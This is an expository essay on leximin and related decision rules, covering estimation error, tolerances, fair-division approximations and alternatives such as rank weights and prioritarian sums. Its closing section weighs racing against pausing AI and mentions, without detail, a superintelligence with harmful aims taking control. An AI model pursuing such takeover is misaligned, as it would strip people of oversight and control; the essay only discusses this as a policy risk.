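The errors may not be independent. If both dry-year estimates rely on the same doubtful rainfall figures, they will be too high or too low together, and much of the error will cancel in the gap between them. With a correlation of 0.99 between the errors, the gap has a standard deviation of only 1.4, and the chance of a wrong sign falls from 47% to 24%. An analyst should therefore estimate the error in the gap itself.

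Sorting estimated outcomes from worst to best can add a bias. Suppose one option truly yields 50 in each of three states, and another yields 48, 90 and 95. Leximin ranks the first option higher. But if every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest of the first option's three estimates will average about 41.5, because it is whichever estimate falls furthest below the true value. The second option's lowest estimate will average about 48, because its other two outcomes are so high that their estimates will rarely be the lowest. Applying leximin to the estimates will give the wrong choice about 70% of the time.

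When the errors have a known limit, a simple safeguard is to treat gaps of up to twice that limit as ties. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if no estimate is wrong by more than some amount, no entry in the sorted list is wrong by more than that amount either. A gap of more than twice the limit must therefore have the right sign.

### Setting a tolerance

The simplest fix is to choose a tolerance and treat any smaller difference as a tie. With a tolerance of 5, the reservoirs and the canal tie in a dry year, and the canal wins because its harvest is larger in a wet year. If two options tie at every rank, the analyst can use exact leximin, because there is no larger difference for a small one to override.

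*A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) traces the idea of treating small differences as ties to the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 studied people comparing options on several attributes in order of importance. In his "lexicographic semiorder", a lead on the most important attribute decides the choice only if it exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the next attribute decides.

A tolerance works well enough when there are only two options. With three, it can produce a cycle. Take a tolerance of 1 and the following options:

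| | Worst outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 |
| B | 0.8 | 10 |
| C | 1.6 | 5 |

A and B differ by 0.8 at rank 1, which is within the tolerance, so they tie there, and A wins at rank 2 by 20 to 10. B and C also differ by 0.8 at rank 1, and B wins at rank 2 by 10 to 5. But C is better than A by 1.6 at rank 1, which is more than the tolerance, so C beats A. Every option therefore loses to another. If the chooser compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the order of the comparisons determines which one she chooses.

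The cycle arises because two differences below the tolerance can add up to one above it. On a single scale this is fairly harmless. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a 1956 model by the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in which a person prefers one item to another only if the difference in utility is large enough to notice. She may notice no difference between 0 and 0.8, or between 0.8 and 1.6, and still prefer 1.6 to 0, but her preferences never form a cycle. Leximin with a tolerance goes on to the next rank whenever there is a tie, and the resulting preferences can form a cycle. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with a related result about people who add up utilities on several scales and overlook small differences on each.

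Cycles can still form with a smaller tolerance, but successive options have to be closer together. Suppose the options are (0, 1,000), (0.8, 990), (1.6, 980) and so on to (40, 500). With a tolerance of 1, each list beats the next. If the ranking is consistent, the first list must then beat the last, although its worst outcome is lower by 40. So a consistent ranking that always ignores differences of less than 1 cannot also give every larger difference absolute priority.

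Even with a tolerance, a difference between the worst outcomes that is large enough to count outweighs any difference between the better ones. With a tolerance of 1, (1.01, 5) still ranks above (0, 1,000,000). The tolerance moves the point where the verdict reverses from a difference of zero to a difference of 1.

### Eliminating options from the whole list

Henzinger and colleagues found a similar cycle with four options, so a rule based on comparing pairs could not select any of them. They also describe a procedure that avoids the problem. It compares the options' worst outcomes and drops every option whose worst outcome falls short of the best of these by more than the tolerance. It then does the same with the second-worst outcomes of the remaining options, and continues through the ranks.

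In the example with A, B and C, C has the best worst outcome, 1.6. A falls short of that by more than 1, so it drops out. Of the two left, B has the better second-worst outcome, 10, so C drops out and B wins. With a tolerance of 0.05, the panel that gives every group 0.01 ties on the worst outcome with the panel that gives one group 0 and the others 1. The second panel then wins on the second-worst outcome.

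This procedure always leaves at least one option, but the result depends on which other options are available. Without C, A would survive the first step and beat B at the second. Adding C changes the choice from A to B, even though C itself is not chosen.

Nor does a tolerance protect the verdict against every error smaller than itself. Henzinger and colleagues give an example that, with a tolerance of 0.01, looks like this:

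| | Worst outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second option | 0.1001 | 0.8 |
| Third option | 0.11 | 0.2 |

The second option's worst outcome is just within 0.01 of the third's, so the option remains and wins with its 0.8. If the analyst underestimates that worst outcome by 0.0002, the estimate is 0.0999 and the option is eliminated. The chooser then gets 0.2 instead of 0.8 because of an error one-fiftieth the size of the tolerance.

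Such errors matter only when an option lies close to the cut-off. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if no estimate is wrong by more than δ, the procedure could have made the same choice from the true values using tolerances within 2δ of the original. These tolerances may vary from one option to another.

### Sorting outcomes into classes

An analyst can sort outcomes into classes and apply leximin to the classes, which removes the cycles without making the verdict depend on the list. For example, outcomes from 0 up to but not including 1 could form one class, those from 1 up to but not including 2 the next, and so on. Every outcome then has a class number, and leximin ranks lists of numbers consistently.

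The difficulty moves to the boundaries. Outcomes of 0.99 and 1.01 fall into different classes, so a difference of 0.02 can decide the verdict and outweigh any gain at a better rank. Outcomes of 1.01 and 1.99 fall into the same class, so a difference of 0.98 counts for nothing. Moving the boundaries can also change the winner, even if every class keeps the same width:

| Class boundaries | Classes of the worst outcomes of A, B and C | Winner |
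|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, … | A and B share a class, C is one higher | C |
| −0.3, 0.7, 1.7, … | B and C share a class, A is one lower | B |

Classes are easiest to defend when the boundary between them is a real threshold, as with the food that had to last until rescue, rather than just a round number.

Estimation error can also put an outcome in the wrong class. If an estimate is 3 above a boundary and has a standard deviation of 10, there is about a 38% chance that the true outcome belongs in a lower class. An analyst can report such cases as doubtful, but the rule treats an outcome just above a boundary exactly like one in the middle of the class.

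### Smoothed leximin for search engines

Computer scientists meet the same difficulty when they use leximin to compare systems. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, applies leximin to search engines and recommender systems. Researchers usually score a system for each query or user and rank systems by their average score. Diaz argues that a provider who wants to give everyone equal access should look first at the people the system serves worst.

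He reanalysed entries to 24 competitions run by the Text Retrieval Conference, along with recommender systems for films, beers and books. He compared rankings of the same systems using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In one 2004 competition with 110 entries and 249 queries, leximin's ranking had a τ of 0.88 with the ranking by minimum score and 0.47 with the ranking by average score. Ranking by minimum score left 54 entries tied, while leximin left 2.

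In each of the three recommendation data sets, all 21 systems had the same minimum score. Leximin's ranking therefore depended entirely on later positions, starting with the second-lowest score, where the definition allows a difference of any size to decide the order.

Diaz suggests smoothing leximin by adding up neighbouring outcomes. Choose a number k and compare the totals of the k worst outcomes. If they are equal, move up one rank, so that the total leaves out the worst outcome and takes in the next one, and compare again. With k = 1 this is ordinary leximin, and when k equals the number of outcomes it is the ranking by average. Two of his lists, (0, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), show the effect:

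| k | Total for the first list | Total for the second list | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Second |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | First |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | First |

On the 2004 entries, the ranking changed gradually from the leximin order to the order by average as k increased.

Smoothing never produces a cycle, because it compares one fixed list of totals with another. It also lets a gain make up for a loss among the k worst outcomes. But no gain outside those k outcomes, however large, can make up for a lower total among them. In Hubin's comparison of (5, 6, 8) with (5, 5, 36), the two worst outcomes add up to 11 and 10. With k = 2, the first option wins by one unit, and would win even if the 36 were a million. Only k = 3, which amounts to comparing plain averages, makes the second option win.

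Independent errors should also affect totals of several outcomes less than they affect single outcomes, and Diaz offers smoothing as a first step toward statistical methods for worst-case evaluation. His experiment measured how much the rankings agreed, but did not test whether smoothing makes them more reliable when the scores come from a different sample of queries.

He also made the scores coarser in two ways, by rounding them to fewer digits and by setting all scores below a threshold to zero. Both made leximin's ranking more like the ranking by average. When only two scores are possible, the rankings are identical, because each depends only on how many queries got the lower score. Someone who applies leximin to outcomes sorted only into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" therefore minimises the number of states with an unacceptable outcome.

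### What an approximate solution guarantees

Researchers in fair division have another reason to allow some slack, which is that exact leximin is often too hard to compute. They look instead for a solution that is nearly as good, but it is not obvious what "nearly" should mean. Suppose the exact winner yields (1, 2, 3). One could accept any solution that reaches at least 90% of the winner at every rank, such as (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). But as Hartman and colleagues pointed out in 2023, accepting 0.9 for the worst outcome might make (0.9, 1,000, 1,000) possible. If we then require 90% of the best that is possible after each concession, the second-worst outcome must be at least 900, and the exact winner is rejected because its second-worst outcome is only 2.

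Their solution was to reject an option only if some rival is substantially better at one rank and at least as good at every worse rank. This relation cannot form a cycle, but it leaves many pairs unranked. With a tolerance of 1, C still beats A, but B neither beats nor loses to A or C, so B and C are both acceptable.

Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, use a weaker test. They multiply all of a rival's outcomes by 0.9, or whatever fraction they have chosen, and require the solution to be at least as good as the result under leximin. They compare the definitions on four solutions, adapting an example from another paper:

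| Solution | At least 90% of the exact winner at every rank | 2023 definition | 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 100) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| (9, 9, 90) | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| (9, 50, 50) | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| (8, 1,000, 1,000) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

All three definitions reject the last solution because 8 is less than 90% of 10. No gain at the other ranks, however large, can make up for a shortfall beyond the tolerance. All three also accept the exact leximin winner, even when it wins by a tiny advantage and does much worse at other ranks. They determine which solutions are permissible, but don't require the user to give up a tiny advantage for a large gain.

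The 2025 definition can also guarantee very little above rank 1. It accepts (9.01, 9.01, 9.01) as a 90% approximation to (10, 10, 100), because 9.01 is more than 90% of 10 and the comparison stops there. If a division is "90% leximin-optimal" in this sense, the worst-off person gets at least 90% of the best possible minimum, but we may know nothing about anyone else's outcome.

Computers can meet the weaker definition in many more problems. Hartman and colleagues showed in 2025 that any method for approximately maximising a weighted total of utilities can be turned into one for approximating leximin with the same percentage accuracy. The solution is a lottery, and the guarantee is about each person's expected utility. Their 2023 method uses the stricter definition but needs a harder calculation at each rank. If that calculation is accurate to 90%, the final solution is accurate to about 89%,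 however many people there are.

Neither result ensures that the solution resembles the exact winner. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, studied when it does. If the available choices are all the lotteries over a finite list, a small enough error at each rank leads to a solution close to the exact one. That covers the pair of predictive models from Diana and colleagues, where the error has to be small enough compared with the gap between the models. But for some other sets of options, no error is small enough. One such set contains the exact winner (0, 0, 1) and, for every e between 0 and 1, the option (−e², e/2, 3/4). A method that allows a shortfall of e at each rank may return the second option, so the best outcome can be 0.75 instead of 1 however small e is.

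### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly applied these algorithms to new fields. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) uses the 2025 method to share electricity among households when there is not enough for all of them at once. It proves that even deciding whether every household can have power half the time is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in every case. If the network branches like a tree, however, the paper's algorithm can approximate leximin as closely as the user likes, although greater accuracy takes longer. Suppose the best possible plan gives the worst-off household 12 hours of power a day. With a tolerance of 1%, every household gets at least 11 hours and 52 minutes. The tolerance here has a clear meaning, a loss of at most eight minutes a day for the worst-off household, and few people would object to that.

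Other researchers still define leximin with exact ties. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses leximin to choose between predictive models that serve several groups and have the same worst-case performance, and its definition includes no tolerance. *Lexicographic Minimax Load Balancing for T-Adaptive Segment Routing* (2026) spreads traffic over a computer network by fixing the heaviest load at its exact minimum before minimizing the second-heaviest. *Multi-Pair Fidelity-Aware Rate Allocation in a Quantum Network* (2026) offers an approximation scheme for sharing a quantum network, but the scheme includes computing an exact leximin division for a simplified problem.

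*Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) mainly concerns estimation error. It studies an algorithm that repeatedly divides goods while learning how much people value them. The researchers show that random variation in those values changes their measure of the algorithm's shortfall by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the effect per round shrinks. But they consider only the worst-off person's total, and the result does not carry over to leximin's later ranks because leximin, unlike maximin, is not continuous.

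*Algorithmic Stability in Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods Among Two Agents* (2020) had already proved a stability bound for dividing goods between two people. It applies to a version of leximin that uses each person's ranking of the possible bundles instead of the values they report. When the reporting errors are small, the bound is a factor of just over 2, which gives some protection but still allows a small mistake to make a considerable difference.

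### Recording the tolerance

Anyone who reports a leximin verdict with a tolerance should state its size and the reason for it. The reason may be that smaller differences are probably errors, or that they would not matter even if they were real. These two reasons can lead to very different tolerances. If the region wants at most a 5% chance that a difference has the wrong sign, it needs a tolerance of about 23. If it can easily buy 5,000 tonnes of grain elsewhere, a tolerance of 5 is enough. Better data would reduce only the first of these tolerances.

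The analyst should also check whether a different tolerance would change the verdict. This is easy for two options, because the verdict can change only when the tolerance passes one of the gaps in the table.

| Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Reservoirs, by 1 in a dry year |
| More than 1 and up to 100 | Canal, by 100 in a wet year |
| More than 100 | Tie |

The region can choose the canal with some confidence, since tolerances of 5 and 23 both support it. A record might read: "We set the tolerance at 5 because we can buy that much grain at little cost. Any tolerance above 1 and up to 100 gives the same verdict."

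Suppose the reservoirs would produce 60 in a dry year instead of 41, making the gap 20. A tolerance of 23 still favours the canal, but a tolerance of 5 favours the reservoirs. An analyst who set the tolerance after seeing the table could get either answer, so it is better to set it beforehand and report that the choice changes the answer. There is about an 8% chance that a gap of 20 has the wrong sign, and losing 20,000 tonnes in a dry year may matter a great deal. Setting a tolerance doesn't determine how much extra grain in a wet year would make up for that loss, so the region has to decide.

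## Giving bad outcomes heavy but limited weight

The region needs a rule that counts losses in dry years heavily but lets a large enough gain in wet years make up for them. Several rules do this.

Hubin's options d3 = (5, 6, 8) and d5 = (5, 5, 36) are a good first test for a replacement for leximin, which chooses d3 and so gives up 28 to gain 1. A replacement should also keep leximin's sound verdicts. For the patient with three possible forms of a disease, it was sensible to choose treatment A = (0, 40, 45) over treatment B = (0, 2, 50), but not to choose treatment C = (0, 3, 10) over B.

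### Equal probabilities

The simplest replacement is to treat every outcome as equally likely, following the principle of insufficient reason, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Harsanyi's theory has this form. He argued that a person with an equal chance of being any member of the society they chose would choose the one with the highest average utility. The averages are 6.33 for d3 and 15.33 for d5, so this rule selects d5. For the treatments, they are 28.3 for A, 17.3 for B and 4.3 for C, so the patient would prefer A to B and B to C.

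Under this rule, a unit counts the same at every rank. The units are utilities, which already reflect the chooser's caution, so the rule is less reckless than it sounds. If her table is in money or years of life, she must first convert the figures to utilities.

The best-known objection is that the result depends on how finely we divide the states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example in which one option yields 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while the other yields 1 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4, so the first option ranks higher. If we split the second state in two, with the same outcomes in each half, the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option ranks higher. In Hubin's table, we would have to split c2 into more than 28 parts before d3 beat d5.

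Leximin has the same weakness, as the street trader's two descriptions of rain showed. Gustafsson proves that it is very hard to avoid:

1. The options (2, 1) and (1, 2) differ only in which state has the better outcome. With no probabilities to separate the states, they should be equally good.
2. Split the second state, and the options become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). If splitting makes no difference, they are still equally good.
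3. The option (2, 2, 1) has the same outcomes as (1, 2, 2) in a different order, so these two are equally good as well.
4. It follows that (2, 1, 1) is as good as (2, 2, 1), although the latter dominates it.

Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule for decisions under ignorance depends on how we divide the states. This dependence is therefore no reason to prefer leximin to assigning the states equal probabilities.

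He suggests treating two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, thinks this could give terrible advice. Suppose you have seen 1,000 ravens, all of them black, and can bet on whether the next one will be black. There are many ways for a raven not to be black, and if each counts as a separate state, the suggestion implies that you should bet against black. Schwarz views more favorably a proposal by the philosopher Roger White, which gives two states equal probability when the evidence is neutral between them. But Schwarz regards this as a way of forming probabilities, and he doubts that anyone is ever unable to form any. An analyst can follow White's proposal without deciding whether Schwarz is right about that, by using whatever evidence there is and assuming equal probabilities only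 where it doesn't favor either state.

### Weighing the worst and the best

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that uses only an option's best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, explains the rule. The chooser picks a number α between 0 and 1, multiplies the best outcome by α and the worst by 1 − α, and adds the results. This gives 5 + 3α for d3 and 5 + 31α for d5. If α is 0, the rule is the same as maximin and the two options tie. For any larger α, d5 wins because its best outcome is higher.

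Hurwicz's rule does badly on the three treatments. Their worst outcomes are all 0, so the best outcome decides, and B beats A by 50 years to 45. But B gives the patient 38 fewer years than A if she has form 2, and only 5 more if she has form 3. B would win even if its best outcome were 45.001 years. So when the worst outcomes tie, the rule has a fault like leximin's, because a tiny difference between the best outcomes can decide the choice.

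Hurwicz's rule does have the advantage that splitting a state never changes the verdict. The blog post includes a proof that a rule with this advantage also neglects the middle. Neither (5, 36, 36) nor (36, 5, 5) distinguishes the last two states, so we can merge them, which leaves (5, 36) and (36, 5). These are equally good if it doesn't matter which state is which. One 36 is therefore as good as two, and anything in between must be equally good too. This makes (5, 6, 36) only as good as (5, 5, 36), even though the first dominates the second.

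### A weight for every rank

M-Phi's *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) sets out the natural repair, which is to give each rank a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. With three states, the chooser can find her weights by asking what guaranteed amount would be as good as getting 1 in one state and 0 in the other two, and what guaranteed amount would be as good as getting 1 in two states and 0 in the third. If her answers are 0.2 and 0.5, the best outcome gets a weight of 0.2, the middle one 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the worst 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

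With these weights, d5 beats d3 by 11.2 to 5.9. For d3 to win, the middle weight would have to be more than 28 times the weight on the best outcome. If the weights are in the proportions 1, w and w², w would have to be below 1/28, as in the earlier calculation. With the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A also ranks above B, and B above C.

The post derives the rule from a list of conditions, one of which needs a restriction. It requires that if A ties with B and C ties with D, then A + C ties with B + D. For example, (0, 1) ties with (1, 0) and with itself. Adding (0, 1) to each side of the first tie gives (0, 2) and (1, 1), which tie only if both ranks have the same weight. Someone who gives worse ranks more weight prefers (1, 1), because the gain in one state makes up for the lack of it in the other. The condition should therefore apply only to options that do well and badly in the same states.

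A more serious difficulty is that weights in a fixed ratio depend heavily on the number of states. Suppose we split every state in Hubin's table into the same number of copies:

| Copies of each state | d3 beats d5 if w is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.514 |
| 10 | 0.717 |
| 100 | 0.967 |

With w = 1/2, d5 wins easily when there are three states, but d3 wins once there are five copies of each state. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe the same effect in societies. If the worse-off of two people counts twice as much as the other, (3, 10) beats (5, 5) by 16 to 15. If we double the population and rank people from worst-off to best-off, with each counting twice as much as the next, the equal distribution wins by 75 to 66.

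Sakamoto's *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles* (2023, revised 2025) gives a much larger example. Each person's weight is only about 1% smaller than that of the next worse-off person, and the formula uses the square root of each person's well-being. For a population of a million, the formula ranks an outcome where everyone has 100 above one where one person has 90, 999 have 100, and 999,000 have 300. An analyst who applied such weights to a million simulated scenarios would almost ignore everything outside the thousand or so worst.

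We can avoid this by attaching the weights to shares of the list instead of to numbered ranks, as the Gini weights that economists use to measure inequality do. For three states they are 5, 3 and 1, from worst to best, and d5 beats d3 by 76 to 51. For six states they are 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The worst third of the list has five-ninths of the total weight in both cases, so splitting every state in two doesn't change the verdict, though splitting only some of the states still can.

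### Prioritarian sums

Prioritarians give an outcome more weight the worse it is, regardless of where it ranks in the list. They adjust each outcome with a function that rises more and more slowly, then add up the results. If they use the natural logarithm, the sums are 5.48 for d3 and 6.80 for d5, so they prefer d5.

Another possible function is −e^(−ku), where u is the outcome and a larger k gives more priority to bad outcomes. The following sums omit c1, where both options yield 5.

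| k | d3 | d5 | d5 if the 36 grew without limit | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.998 | −0.634 | −0.607 | d5 |
| 0.3 | −0.256 | −0.223 | −0.223 | d5 |
| 0.4 | −0.131 | −0.135 | −0.135 | d3 |
| 0.5 | −0.068 | −0.082 | −0.082 | d3 |

Once k exceeds about 0.38, d3 wins however much the 36 is increased. Every outcome has an adjusted value below 0, so increasing the 36 can only bring its contribution to d5's sum up to almost 0. The 5 in c2 still contributes −0.082 when k is 0.5, and d3's whole sum is already higher than that.

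The function is smooth, so the verdict doesn't jump. As the 6 in d3 falls towards 5, the two options tie before d5 becomes the better one. With k = 0.5, a large enough gain can make up for a deciding difference of up to about 0.5, but no gain can make up for a larger one. Someone who replaces leximin with this formula may therefore keep the unlimited exchange rate for these larger differences without noticing.

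Logarithms have no upper limit, so a large enough gain can always make up for a loss between positive outcomes. But the logarithm of an outcome falls without limit as the outcome approaches 0, so avoiding a 0 has absolute priority. Since all three treatments can lead to immediate death, logarithms can't rank them unless the patient sets form 1 aside. Square roots have neither problem. They give sums of 13.0 for A, 8.5 for B and 4.9 for C, and they rank d5 above d3 by 10.5 to 7.5. Anyone choosing a function should check how it behaves for very good and very bad outcomes before looking at ordinary ones.

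When the columns are states, a prioritarian sum gives the same ranking as expected utility with equal probabilities and a cautious utility scale. If the chooser built her utility scale from choices between lotteries, adjusting the outcomes again counts her caution twice. When the columns are people, the adjustment expresses a moral view about who should benefit and can make sense even if the outcomes are already utilities.

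### Floor rules

Hare's rule, which Hubin reports, guarantees a minimum and then maximises utility, much as most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups wanted. If the floor is 5, Hubin's third option, d4 = (4, 22, 36), is excluded and d5 beats d3. If the floor is 4, all three options qualify and d4 wins with an average of 20.7. Hubin notes that people could agree on such a rule without knowing where the floor will be, and leave legislators to set it later. But the legislators' decision matters a lot, because raising the floor from 4 to 4.001 changes the choice from d4 to d5, which lowers the outcome in c2 by 17 and raises the outcome in c1 by only 1.

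A floor rule gives no answer when every option can end below the floor. Suppose the patient sets a floor of 10 years. All three treatments fail, because form 1 kills her at once whichever she takes. If she lowers the floor until a treatment qualifies, the floor reaches 0 and all three qualify. If she ignores form 1, only A meets the floor of 10. But if only B and C are available, the rule again gives no answer, because they give her 2 and 3 years if she has form 2.

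She could instead add up how far each treatment falls short of the floor. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, in which the smallest total shortfall wins and outcomes above the floor matter only in a tie. With a floor of 10, B falls short by 10 for form 1 and by 8 for form 2, while C falls short by 10 and 7. C wins because its total is 17 and B's is 18. (Fleurbaey and colleagues apply a function such as the square root to each shortfall before adding, but C still wins.) The rule now gives an answer, but it is the same as leximin's, and the patient gives up 40 years to gain one.

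### One grave loss against many trivial gains

When the columns are people, limited weight allows many trivial gains to well-off people to make up for one person's ruin. If we add up square roots, one person's fall from 9 to 0 lowers the total by 3, and another's rise from 10,000 to 10,001 adds about 0.005, so around 600 such rises would offset the fall. Fleurbaey and colleagues ask whether a theory can avoid this without returning to absolute priority.

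They look for a theory that meets two conditions. Under the priority condition, a benefit to a very badly off person outweighs small enough losses to the best off, however many of the best off there are. The aggregation condition is a version of Minimal Aggregation, the weak requirement that leximin fails. Their illustration assumes that a gain of at least 2 for someone near the bottom outweighs losses of at most 1 for each person at the top. It also assumes that, in a society of five or more, a loss of less than 5 to one person matters less than gains of at least 50 to all the others. The argument then runs as follows:

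1. In a society of 500 people, 100 have 0 and 400 have 200.
2. Give one of the poor people 3 and take 1 from each of the 400. By the priority condition, this is an improvement.
3. Do the same for each of the other poor people. At the end, 100 people have 3 and 400 have 100. If improvements never run in a circle, the starting point can't be better than this.
4. Now take a society of five. By the aggregation condition, (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100).
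5. A hundred copies of these two societies are the starting point and the end point of the first three steps. If copying everyone makes no difference to the ranking, the starting point is better after all.

A theory can therefore meet both conditions only if its rankings can form a cycle or change when we copy everyone. Weights that double with each step down the list avoid this conflict because copying everyone can change the rankings they produce. The total shortfall rule avoids it by giving up aggregation for gains above the floor.

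Another approach minimises the largest individual complaint, where a person's complaint is how much they lose compared with the other option. When the approach is applied to states instead of people, the complaints become a single chooser's possible regrets. With square roots, the largest possible regret is 3.2 for d3 and only 0.2 for d5, so d5 is better. The approach also selects A over B and B over C, but it can produce cycles. In Fleurbaey and colleagues' example, (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15).

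Sakamoto offers a different compromise by weakening aggregation. He first proves that the priority condition conflicts with any rule under which some fixed number of large gains always outweighs one small loss. This holds even if copying everyone may change the ranking. But there is no such conflict if the large gains have to reach a fixed share of the population, such as half. The formula he proposes adds two parts:

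λ × (sum of shortfalls below the floor, as negative numbers) + (1 − λ) × (average outcome)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 1/2 and the population is a million. If one person below the floor gains 10 and stays below it, the formula adds about 5. If everyone else is above the floor and loses 1, the formula subtracts only 0.5, and it would subtract no more if there were a billion of them. But if half the population gains 10, the formula adds at least 2.5, which outweighs a loss of 1 to someone below the floor.

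The formula also works when every option can end below the floor. With λ = 1/2 and a floor of 10, A scores 9.2, B scores −0.3 and C scores −6.3. Like doubling weights, though, the formula depends on the number of columns, because it adds up the shortfalls but averages the outcomes. If we split each form of the disease into 14 or more identical subtypes, C beats B. Sakamoto lets λ vary with the size of the population, so an analyst could lower λ as the number of states grows.

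Fleurbaey and colleagues' proof works equally well when the columns are states, but a single chooser can more easily avoid its conclusion. She can hardly reject the condition about copying, because a hundred copies of each state are just a longer description of the same choice, whereas the number of people in a society is a fact about it. But she has little reason to accept the priority condition, since nobody in her case suffers for the sake of others. Accepting a worse outcome in one state for slightly better outcomes in 400 is a gamble that may well be a good one. She can therefore add up square roots over states without the drawback that this has in a society.

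### Small preferences with large consequences

*Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson 2022) describes a difficulty that is harder for a single chooser to escape. Suppose that, whatever the welfare level w, a prioritarian would rather have Ann and Bob both at w than have Ann at w − 0.9 and Bob at w + 1. This preference seems modest, since she gives up only 0.1 in total to help the worse-off person. But it commits her to preferring an outcome with everyone at w to one with half the people at w − 8 and the other half above w by any amount, however large.

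We can see why by comparing successive units of well-being. Her preference implies that each unit is worth less than 0.9 times the unit just below it. Let the last unit before w be worth 1. All the units above w, however many there are, are then worth less than

0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9

in total. The eight units just below w are worth at least

1 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.81 + … + 1/0.9⁷ ≈ 11.9

so no gain above w can make up for losing them. A function that fits her preference at every level has to flatten out, as −e^(−ku) does. Square roots escape because they favour Ann only when w is below about 4.5.

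Limiting such preferences to people who are not very well off helps a prioritarian only somewhat. Suppose she prefers two people at w to one at w − 0.75 and one at w + 1, but only for levels up to 100. Nebel and Stefánsson calculate that she must still prefer everyone having 75 to half having 55 and half having 1.67 million.

Rank weights avoid this result but lead to a similar one in large populations. If each person in a population of 10,000 has 0.9 times the weight of the person just below them, a loss of 2 to each person in the worse-off half outweighs a gain of about 10²²⁹ to each person in the better-off half.

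Nebel and Stefánsson adapted their argument about prioritarians from a theorem about risk that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000, so the argument applies unchanged to a single chooser. If she maximises expected utility and would always refuse an even chance of losing 0.9 or gaining 1, she must also refuse an even chance of losing 8 or gaining any amount, however large.

She could accept the extreme consequence, but she would have gained little by giving up leximin. Or she could give up the small preference and be almost neutral about small risks. The second option seems better when the numbers are utilities, because taking an equal chance of losing 0.9 or gaining 1 is not disastrous. Anyone who uses a small example to decide how much priority to give bad outcomes should work out what that priority implies in large ones.

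### Capping the expected harm

In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) have the planner choose the policy change that raises the average outcome most while keeping expected harm under a cap. They count a person as harmed if that person does worse than they would have under the existing policy. Since nobody can observe the same patient under two treatments, the planner has to assume that as few patients would do well on both as the data allow.

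One of their examples has two groups of patients. The share who do well among those now on the worst treatment would change as follows:

| Group | On the current treatment | On the best treatment | Average gain | Most who could be harmed | Gain divided by possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8 |

At most 15% of group 1 could be harmed, because only 15% do well now. In group 2 the limit is 5%, because only 5% do badly on the best treatment. Group 1 has the larger average gain, but group 2 should switch first because it gains more for each unit of possible harm. The planner keeps switching groups in order of this ratio until the possible harm reaches the cap.

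The same idea separates the sound and unsound choices among the patient's treatments. She could lose at most one year by switching from C to B, but she could lose 38 by switching from A to B. A five-year cap on such losses would allow the first switch and rule out the second.

A cap on harm only partly replaces leximin. Scauda and colleagues assume that the planner knows the chances of each outcome under each treatment, at least within each group, so their method is not designed for decisions under ignorance. The result also depends on which policy is already in place. Because the cap applies to the whole population, one group may bear most of the harm.

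At the cap, no gain in the average can justify even the smallest further harm. A planner can at least calculate how much average gain the cap rules out. If group 1 is next in line when the possible harm reaches the cap, raising the cap by one percentage point would raise the average by about 3.3 points.

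## Racing or pausing AI when the worst outcomes are equally bad

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether to keep building more powerful systems as fast as possible or to pause. Some think either course could end in human extinction. If they are right, the two policies may have the same worst outcome, and someone who follows leximin has to choose between them by their second-worst outcomes.

The danger of racing is better known than the danger of pausing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats extinction as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They want a worldwide ban. Bostrom replies that going without superintelligence isn't safe either. Humanity would still face other threats to its survival, which he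 expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear. A pause could also make AI itself more dangerous. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended, without the world having had practice living with weaker systems. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, a position much like Washkansky's.

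The second-worst outcomes of racing and pausing differ. After a race, a superintelligence with harmful aims might take control but leave people alive. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that such an AI would kill everyone. A worldwide pause would need a powerful enforcement system, which Bostrom warns could lead to global totalitarianism. Someone who can't say which of these two outcomes is worse can't use leximin to choose between racing and pausing.

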